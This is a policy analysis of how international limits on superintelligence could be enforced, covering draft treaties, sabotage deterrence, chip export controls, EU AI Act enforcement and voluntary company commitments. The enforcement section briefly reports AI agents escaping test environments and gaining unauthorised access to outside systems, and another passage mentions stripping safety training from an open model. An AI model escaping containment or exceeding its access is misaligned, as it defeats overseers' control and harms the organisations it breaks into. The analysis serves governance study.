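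The Protective Actions clause also conflicts with international law on the use of force. The draft cites self-defence, but its case for striking early goes well beyond what most governments accept. Parties can promise each other not to retaliate, and might consent in advance to strikes on their own territory, but a non-party has agreed to neither. The Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if it conflicts with a basic rule that no state may set aside, such as the ban on aggression. Scher and colleagues reply that states already use force against weapons programmes, and that writing down the conditions makes the threat clearer and harder to abuse.

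MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that parties need not enforce the ban against non-parties, only assist or not impede reasonable measures against them. These measures begin with trade restrictions, under which non-parties could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. MIRI also recommends banning imports of non-parties' AI services. Citizens of member states could not fund, teach or work for a forbidden project abroad. A country outside the agreement would gradually lose its existing chips as they wore out. These measures would work well against most countries if the United States and China both joined, but poorly if either stayed out.

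Scher and colleagues also suggest that parties could explore making it a crime against humanity to build superintelligence deliberately. Opinio Juris' *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (2025) recommends studying the International Criminal Court, without presenting it as a model to copy. The court has no police and relies on its members to arrest suspects. Mongolia, a member, did not arrest President Putin when he visited in 2024, despite the court's warrant against him.

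Under the draft, a state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment during that year. It could still face Protective Actions afterwards. A government that had decided to race would have little reason to cooperate. The draft concedes that sanctions did not stop North Korea, and it mentions stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips. Either side might use its switch in a crisis over Taiwan, for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

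Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They describe a path that starts with declarations and information sharing and later reaches binding limits. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) asks whether states would accept the necessary monitoring, and suggests that steering development towards technology that favours defenders may be more feasible than restricting it. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan for a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries would approach superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of one year. Governments would give up less under a slowdown, so they would have less reason to break it. But inspectors would have to check a limit that kept rising, and anyone who cheated would start closer to superintelligence.

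### ControlAI's plan and China's political system

The non-profit ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, proposes three phases in its plan *A Narrow Path*. In the first, countries would use national law to prevent the development of superintelligence for 20 years. They would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems or can escape their environment, and require licences for models above a certain size. Independent national regulators could halt training runs, withdraw licences and dissolve companies. In the second phase, international institutions would keep rivalry from destroying these measures. The third phase is research into powerful AI that people can control.

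*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), by the group's founder, proposes that the United States ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition. Members would respond to a non-member's attempt to develop it with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation. The argument depends on the claim that no country has an interest in a technology that could overpower its own security forces, and that claim will not persuade governments that expect to control the technology.

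The plan's independent regulators would be hard to create in China, where regulators answer to the Communist Party. In 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a huge payments company, two days before trading was due to begin. They clearly had the power to stop a company, but they used it when the leadership wanted them to. If the leadership wanted a company to succeed, a regulator might overlook its unreported training run.

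Local officials are another weak point, because their careers depend partly on growth and investment. During the clean-air campaign China began in 2013, local governments in some industrial provinces under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspectors. A city with a successful AI company could likewise delay an inspection or make a safety report look better than it should. The company might also train several models below the licensing limit and combine them.

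China's nuclear power industry offers a better model, with international inspectors working alongside national agencies that are part of the Party-led state. An AI treaty could similarly require regulators to be competent and to let outsiders check their results, instead of requiring them to be independent. The United States might need this too, since American regulators face pressure from companies and the White House. However, this approach would only help against cheating by local officials and companies. If the Chinese leadership decided to cheat, strong central control would make that easier to organise. Dependence on foreign chips would restrain the leadership only until China could make enough of its own.

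### Deterring a race by threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, argues that rival states could restrain each other without a treaty. The paper argues that a state close to superintelligence would either dominate its rivals or lose control of the system, and that the rivals could accept neither. Because data centres are large and fragile, the rivals could stop the project, first through spies and cyberattacks and if necessary with missiles. Each state would expect this and so would not try to build superintelligence.

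Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction", and believe it already roughly describes the situation. They want governments to make it more stable by explaining in advance how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities, and allowing some inspections. The idea has an advantage over a treaty because it needs no signature or shared ethics and applies to states that refuse to join any agreement.

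The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak because the timing differs. A nuclear power can wait until an enemy has attacked and still destroy it. Sabotage has to come before a rival's AI project succeeds, so a government must recognise the critical moment, decide to act and hit the right target. If each step has a 70% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is about 34%. The first is probably the hardest, because a better algorithm gives no sign visible to a satellite. Defenders of the idea reply that a government need not be certain of sabotage to fear it. But a leader who expects a decisive advantage from success might accept a one-in-three risk of losing a data centre.

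Sabotage also mostly just delays development. The developer can keep copies of the model elsewhere, and would probably rebuild underground or spread the work over many sites. It is also unclear what should trigger an attack, since ordinary commercial development leads gradually towards the same systems that an attack would be meant to stop. A nervous government might respond to a product launch by striking too early, and so start a war between nuclear powers.

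These dangers are smaller if sabotage is the last resort for enforcing a treaty, because inspectors can calm false fears and everyone knows from the agreed limit what would count as a violation. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* proposes intermediate steps, such as off-switches that states would operate collectively, and would have a single state intervene only in extreme cases. An attack can also destroy the knowledge that later enforcement depends on, as happened when inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium after its enrichment plants were bombed.

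### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that governments use AI agents that obey their instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. For example, if two states had agreed not to attack each other's power grids and a general told a military agent to prepare such an attack, the agent would refuse. The paper calls such an agreement an "AI-guiding treaty" because its text directly limits what the agent may do.

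Developers already train models to follow written principles, and they could train AI agents to follow a treaty in a similar way. An agent could interpret the treaty using the Vienna Convention's rules, or the parties could write special rules and appoint arbitrators. *Treaty-Following AI* recommends that the law treat an agent's acts as acts of the state that deploys it, so that a government can't blame a breach on its software.

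If the agents were reliable, each side might be able to inspect the other's orders to them less intrusively. But a government could show inspectors a law-abiding agent and secretly run a different one, or retrain the first until it stopped refusing. Each side would still have to check which model the other was using, and neither will readily give inspectors access to its military systems. The paper does not cover agents deployed by companies, although companies build most of the technology.

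The proposal is most useful for governments that want to keep a promise but fear mistakes or disobedient subordinates. It can do nothing about a government that refuses to sign. It also makes loopholes more important, because an agent that will not break a treaty may still look for the most damaging act the treaty allows.

### What chip export controls have achieved

American restrictions on AI chips for China are the longest test of economic pressure in this field. They have changed repeatedly:

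| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States bars sales of the most powerful AI chips and advanced chipmaking equipment to China |
| October 2023 | It extends the ban to weaker chips that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market |
| January 2025 | President Biden issues limits on chip sales to most of the world; President Trump's administration drops them in May |
| April 2025 | The administration blocks Nvidia's H20 chip, then agrees in the summer to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue |
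| December 2025 | Trump announces that China may buy the stronger H200, with the government taking 25% |
| November 2026 | The Commerce Department moves to tighten the rules again, including for chips that Chinese customers rent abroad |

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were comparable to H100s and a single project had collected them, that project could have performed 10²⁷ FLOP in about seven months.

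The controls have still hurt Chinese AI companies. The founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek said in 2024 that the chip bans were a bigger problem for his company than a lack of money. In June 2025 an American official told Congress that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, could produce no more than 200,000 that year, whereas Nvidia sells millions. But the bans have also given Chinese chipmakers a protected market at home. When the United States allowed H20 sales again, the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the chips, presumably to avoid depending on a supplier that the United States could cut off at any time.

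US controls on chip exports to China are poor evidence on whether export controls could enforce a treaty, because the United States never offered to lift them in return for limits on AI. A penalty deters only if the target can avoid it by complying. Threatening to withhold chips has no force if China is already barred from buying them. US policy has also changed so often, sometimes in exchange for a share of the sales revenue, that Beijing has little reason to think compliance would be rewarded. To use chips as leverage, the United States would have to sell them under clear conditions and stop if China broke those conditions. Even then, the chips already delivered would keep working for years.

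Governments have begun to control models as well. According to Miotti, the Trump administration used export controls in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, which led the company to disable both. The rule applied to allies too. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through a website or app, and it exempts technology that is already public. Both powers are thus creating the legal means to withhold AI from other countries, which they could use against a state that broke a treaty or against anyone they wanted to pressure.

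### Rewards for joining

A state with no frontier developers may join in return for access to AI. Under MIRI's proposal, members would get time on the coalition's computers for approved uses, and poorer countries would get technical help. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement for the most advanced chips, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists incentives as one of five processes that an agreement needs, alongside scientific consensus, standards, audits and verification. States would be easier to persuade to accept that paper's proposal than a ban, because it would allow development above a compute threshold under strict oversight.

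Enforcement is difficult because one side often has to deliver first. A country that closes its AI programme in return for a share of future profits cannot easily restart it years later if the payments stop. *Treaty-Following AI* names this as one of the main obstacles to agreements on advanced AI. Ukraine gave up the nuclear warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, but Russia later invaded it.

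The form of a reward determines whether the supplier can withdraw it after a breach. The owner of a data centre can cut off a foreign customer within minutes, so rented computing power makes a treaty easier to enforce but is risky for the recipient to rely on. Chips on the recipient's soil are safer for the recipient because the supplier cannot take them back. A sensible compromise would be to deliver chips in small batches to sites under inspection, sending each batch only if inspectors report no violations.

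China would want chips more than rented computing power, but the chips would also increase its ability to cheat. The United States could reduce this risk by starting inspections before the first delivery.

### What Europe could use, and at what price

Europe's strongest leverage is ASML's monopoly on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. The Netherlands has already used most of it against China. It has never licensed the export of these machines to China, and since 2023 it has also restricted some older types. It could still stop the remaining sales and the servicing of machines that Chinese factories already own. That would be expensive for ASML, which earned more than a third of its 2024 revenue in China. It would also encourage China to replace ASML's machines with its own, and Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine.

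Europe could in theory stop supplying lithography machines to the factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States that make chips for American companies. Existing machines would keep running for a while, so the main effect would be fewer chips in later years. The United States could respond by withholding the machines' light sources, which an ASML subsidiary makes in San Diego. It could also withhold AI chips, cloud services or military protection, and Europe would miss any of these sooner than the United States would miss new machines.

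Even a small dispute with China can harm European industry. In the autumn of 2025, the Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in the Netherlands. China then blocked exports from the company's Chinese plant, and European carmakers began to run short of parts. The Dutch government suspended its order after seven weeks. China also dominates the processing of rare earths, which European industry needs for motors and magnets.

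The EU has broader leverage through access to its market of about 450 million people. It could admit AI services only from countries that had joined a treaty, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members. The Montreal restrictions cost members little, but a ban on AI services would cut European companies off from the best models while their competitors kept them. The US government has also threatened tariffs over much milder European rules for technology companies. A ban based on a provider's home country would also punish a careful American company for its government's refusal to join.

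The EU's decision-making rules weaken its threats. Foreign-policy sanctions require all 27 governments to agree, so one government close to Beijing or Washington can block them. The EU can adopt trade measures by a qualified majority, and since 2023 it has had a law for retaliating against economic pressure from other countries. This law would help if China or the United States punished Europe for supporting a treaty, but it doesn't cover a refusal to sign, which is not economic pressure. The Dutch government, not the EU, grants export licences for ASML's machines.

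Europe would have more influence if it acted with Taiwan and South Korea, which make chips, and Japan, which supplies essential materials and equipment. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes that such countries form a coalition and use trade restrictions to press others, including superpowers, to accept verified limits. A joint embargo would be much harder to get around than a Dutch one. However, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on the United States for defence and would probably hesitate longer than Europe.

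The coalition's leverage is more credible as something to offer. An agreement between the United States and China would need the Netherlands to track lithography machines and refuse them to anyone outside the agreement, which is why MIRI counts it among the key players. In return, Europe could ask for a seat on the governing council, prompt warnings about AI accidents, and a say in approving training runs on its own territory. This would give Europe a part in enforcing limits if the two powers agreed to them, but it would not force either power to accept them.

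## How companies outside Europe can be bound

Europe cannot force the United States or China to join a treaty, but it can set conditions for American and Chinese companies that want European customers. These companies had no vote on the European rules, and some openly reject them. Whether they comply depends largely on how much they earn in Europe and whether European authorities can reach any of that money.

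### How the AI Act applies to foreign developers

The AI Act covers anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to the legal text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*. It also covers foreign companies if people in the EU use their systems' output. For example, if a Texan firm ranks job applicants for a German employer, the Act applies even if the firm's software runs only in Texas.

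The main duties of frontier developers concern general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. The model's provider, usually its developer, must document it, give information about it to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content.

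The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its provider must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before offering a general-purpose model there. The representative keeps the documentation for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A representative who has reason to believe the developer is breaking the rules must resign and tell the AI Office why.

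Most of these duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. The Commission can now demand documents and test models itself. It can also request safety measures, or ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to its *Article 93* page. A company that ignores such a request risks a fine.

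### What a breach could cost

The maximum fine for the provider of a general-purpose model is 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. Suppose a company has a turnover of €100 billion and earns a fifth of it in Europe:

1. 3% of €100 billion is €3 billion.
2. This is more than €15 million, so the maximum fine is €3 billion.
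3. The company's European turnover is €20 billion, so the fine would equal 15% of a year's sales there.

For a start-up with a turnover of €50 million, 3% would be €1.5 million, so the €15 million limit would apply. According to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*, fines for practices banned by Article 5 can reach 7% of turnover, which would be €7 billion for a company with a turnover of €100 billion.

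Actual fines will probably be lower. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and the fine must be proportionate. The EU's Court of Justice can reduce or cancel it. A company can avoid future fines by leaving Europe, which makes sense if complying would cost more than its European profits.

Fines have little effect on a company with no assets in Europe. Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition database from billions of photographs taken from the internet without permission. Between 2022 and 2024, data protection authorities in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands fined it about €90 million in total. Clearview said EU law did not apply to it and is not known to have paid. American courts generally don't enforce other countries' penalties. But Google and Microsoft have subsidiaries, data centres and large customers in Europe, so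 they can't ignore a fine in the same way.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice details how developers can meet their duties for general-purpose models. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories in August 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, plus xAI, which signed one chapter.

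| Company | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 14 others | Signed all three chapters | Mostly an easier way to prove compliance |
| xAI | Signed only the chapter on safety and security | It called the copyright rules an overreach and other parts harmful to innovation |
| Meta | Refused | It objected to legal uncertainty and to measures beyond the AI Act |
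| Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek | Not on the list | Unclear |

Meta refused to sign the EU code of practice, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025). The AI Act still applies to Meta, and a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission by other means that it complies. Signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

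The signatures are weak evidence that the code changed anyone's behaviour. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had published their own safety policies before it existed, so they may have signed because it required little more. The same selection problem makes treaties hard to evaluate. xAI's choice is more informative because the company accepted the rules on catastrophic risks but rejected those on copyright. Governments outside Europe might make a similar distinction in a treaty.

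### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents foreign developers in the EU. Mätzler described supervision before then as very cooperative. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

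Two incidents that summer gave the requests some urgency. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and asked for more, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

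It is uncertain whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The Commission can cite Article 55, which requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use (Springlex, *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*). A company could answer that it becomes a provider only when it places a model on the EU market, so an unreleased model is outside the law. If the company is right, the Act has the same gap for research and development as the Council of Europe's convention.

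By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced any fine under the rules for general-purpose models. Its resources are modest. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that had urged the Commission to act early, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That seems sensible, since a few dozen people can't closely examine every developer.

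### Whether companies adopt European rules worldwide

If a company finds it cheaper to make one product for the whole world than a separate one for Europe, European rules can protect people elsewhere too. Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect". The effect would partly make up for the lack of a treaty, but companies have responded to EU rules in quite different ways.

| EU rule or concern | What the company did | Where |
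|---|---|---|
| Privacy law, 2018 | Microsoft extended the main rights to all its customers | Worldwide |
| Privacy law, 2018 | Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish terms to its American ones | Protection stayed European |
| Common charger | Apple put the required socket on its new iPhones in 2023 | Worldwide |
| Competition rules for large platforms | Apple allowed rival app stores on iPhones in 2024 | Only the EU at first |
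| Competition rules for large platforms | Apple delayed its main AI features by several months | The EU |
| Uncertainty about EU regulation | Meta excluded EU users from the licence for its Llama models that process images | The EU |

Apple changed its charger everywhere because making two kinds of phone is expensive. It could open its app store in one region by changing software, and had a financial reason to keep it closed elsewhere. AI companies can similarly add a label or switch off a feature for European users alone. In January 2026 the Commission began investigating the social network X over sexual images that its AI tool Grok produced, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. X stopped some image editing worldwide, but said it would block other images of real people only where they were illegal.

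European rules are more likely to spread when they affect how developers train and test a model, because training a separate frontier model for Europe would be very expensive. When a company runs a safety test for the AI Office, it also learns something about the model it sells in Brazil. But it is difficult to tell how far European rules are responsible for such tests, because California has also required large developers to publish safety policies since 2026, and several did so before either law applied.

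Withdrawal harms Europeans. When Meta kept its image models out of the EU, European developers lost access to tools their competitors could use, and people outside Europe gained no protection.

### Pressure from Washington

The US government treats much EU enforcement against American companies as an attack on American business. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google in 2026 under its competition rules for large platforms, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price", Soares reported. In December 2025 the United States had barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who helped write the EU's rules for online platforms, from entering the country. The administration also criticised the Code of Practice.

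This pressure has not stopped the EU from fining American companies. It may affect which cases the Commission opens and how large the fines are, but outsiders can't observe the cases it decides not to bring. A company that expects its government to retaliate has less reason to settle. A treaty would help, because an American government that had agreed to the same rules would find it harder to call their enforcement an attack.

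### Voluntary promises

Companies can also make promises that no law requires. Developers that made the Seoul commitments of 2024 had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish their safety policies. By March 2025, 20 companies had made the commitments, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, counted 12 companies with such policies. Zhipu AI was not among the 12, and xAI had published only a draft before the deadline.

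The companies that published policies could also change them. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might loosen its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training when its safeguards lagged behind its models' abilities. In both cases, the company risked falling behind if it kept a promise that its rivals had not made. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a safety report on it, and 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise. Google disagreed, and nobody had the power to decide whether it had broken the promise.

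The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) described a single page that demands "robust internal controls" and outside auditors but sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". The first version also had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to the following dates, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

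| By the end of | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | A safety team of its own, a contract with an outside auditor, and a public timetable for technical safeguards |
| January 2027 | Basic company standards for these safeguards and, if possible, a compliance review by independent board members |

The dates make it easy to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wants auditors to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders. An auditor who depends on the company for the next contract has a reason to be lenient, and the public might never see the findings.

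Meta signed the White House accord after refusing the European code. The two decisions are consistent, because the accord is much less detailed and comes from Meta's own government. Public promises can have some legal force in the United States, because the Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, but vague wording makes deception hard to prove. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. The White House is considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

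The European Commission has also begun to try persuasion. On 16 September 2026 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said she would invite the main frontier laboratories to discuss how the EU could support industry efforts to "pace the frontier" (The News International, *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks*, 2026). Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reported that some members of the European Parliament doubted Europe could have much influence when most leading developers are elsewhere.

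The Commission has two legal tools that could make such talks useful. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, if the provider of a model with systemic risk offers safety commitments in a formal dialogue, the Commission can make them binding. The Commission also enforces EU competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to limit production or technical development. Laboratories that agreed with each other to slow down might break that law, so the Commission could tell them in advance what kind of cooperation it would accept. Neither tool would bind a laboratory that stayed out of both the talks and the European market.

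### A treaty that makes states police their companies

The Anti-Bribery Convention of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, deals with a similar problem. Companies used to bribe officials in other countries to win contracts, and their home governments tolerated it. Germany even let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxes. The United States banned foreign bribery in 1977, and American companies complained of losing business to rivals who could still pay bribes. The US government then pressed other exporting countries to adopt the same ban.

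The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention has been in force since 1999 and has 46 parties. Each party must make it a crime to bribe a foreign official and must be able to punish companies as well as individuals. Article 5 forbids prosecutors from considering the national economic interest or relations with another state. Experts from other parties visit each country to examine its laws and cases, and they publish their findings even if that country's government objects.

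The convention made some large cases possible. In 2008 the German company Siemens agreed to pay about $1.6 billion to American and German authorities. The reviews have also led to stricter laws. In 2006 Britain stopped an investigation into the arms maker BAE Systems' dealings with Saudi Arabia, citing national security. The other parties repeatedly criticised the decision, and Britain passed a much stricter bribery law in 2010.

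But most parties have enforced the convention poorly. Nearly half had not punished anyone for foreign bribery after two decades. In 2022 the campaign group Transparency International found active enforcement in only two of 47 exporting countries, the United States and Switzerland. American prosecutors did much of the enforcement, since they could also charge foreign companies that sold shares in the United States. This made the system dependent on one government. In February 2025 President Trump paused enforcement of the American law, arguing that it put American companies at a disadvantage. Prosecutors resumed in June with narrower priorities.

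Research in Vietnam suggests that the convention can affect companies' behaviour abroad. Nathan Jensen and Edmund Malesky (2018) anonymously surveyed foreign companies there and found that those from member countries bribed less once the reviews became stricter. But in later work with two colleagues, they found signs that competitors from countries outside the convention bribed more. China and India have never joined the convention.

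An AI treaty could copy most of this design. Each party would have to punish its own companies for offences such as hiding a serious accident or training a forbidden model in another country. Moving a data centre abroad would not help a company if its home state still had to prosecute it. Negotiators should also copy Article 5 of the convention, since many governments regard their AI companies as national champions. The design would be much less effective if either the United States or China stayed out, as would a limit on frontier models.

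American companies once wanted the anti-bribery rules they faced extended to their competitors, and AI companies under strict national rules might want the same. Anthropic's proposal to pace development worldwide fits this pattern. But the leading companies now face light rules at home, so few have a commercial reason to ask for a treaty.

### Models that anyone can download

All these methods need a company that somebody can fine, audit or prosecute. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, because its developer publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it works. Several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

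In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people in Italy could still download its models or use them through other companies' services.

The AI Act imposes few duties on the developers of many open models. Article 53 exempts these models from the documentation duties if they come with a free licence and enough public information, and their developers need no representative in the EU. The exemptions do not cover models with systemic risk, but Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took less than half the compute at which the Act presumes such a risk. The developer of a new open model trained with similar compute would need little more than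 a copyright policy and a summary of the training content.

Developers can also pass their duties on to other companies. According to Freshfields, a law firm, a developer that clearly excludes use in the EU is no longer the model's provider there. If another company builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the provider. A small firm may then have to answer for a model it did not train and can't fully document.

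Even a cooperative developer could not recall an open model, because the copies are on other people's disks. The developer also cannot stop those people from removing the model's safeguards. In 2023, researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. The Commission could ask hosting platforms to delete a dangerous model, which would slow its spread but would not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

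European authorities can still act against those who use a model. A bank in Europe that uses a downloaded Chinese model to reject loan applicants can be fined like any other bank. This should work for most rights violations, because the harm comes from an identifiable employer, company or public body. It works badly against a criminal who uses a model at home to attack a hospital's computers, because the police would have to find the person first.

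A model has to be tested for the most dangerous abilities before its developer publishes the weights. If the developer has no business in Europe, only its home government can compel this. China and the United States both have reasons to hesitate, since free models win users abroad for their companies. But each is also exposed to models released in the other country. A duty to test before publication might therefore be easier to negotiate than a limit on training, although each government would have to trust the other's tests or be allowed to repeat them.
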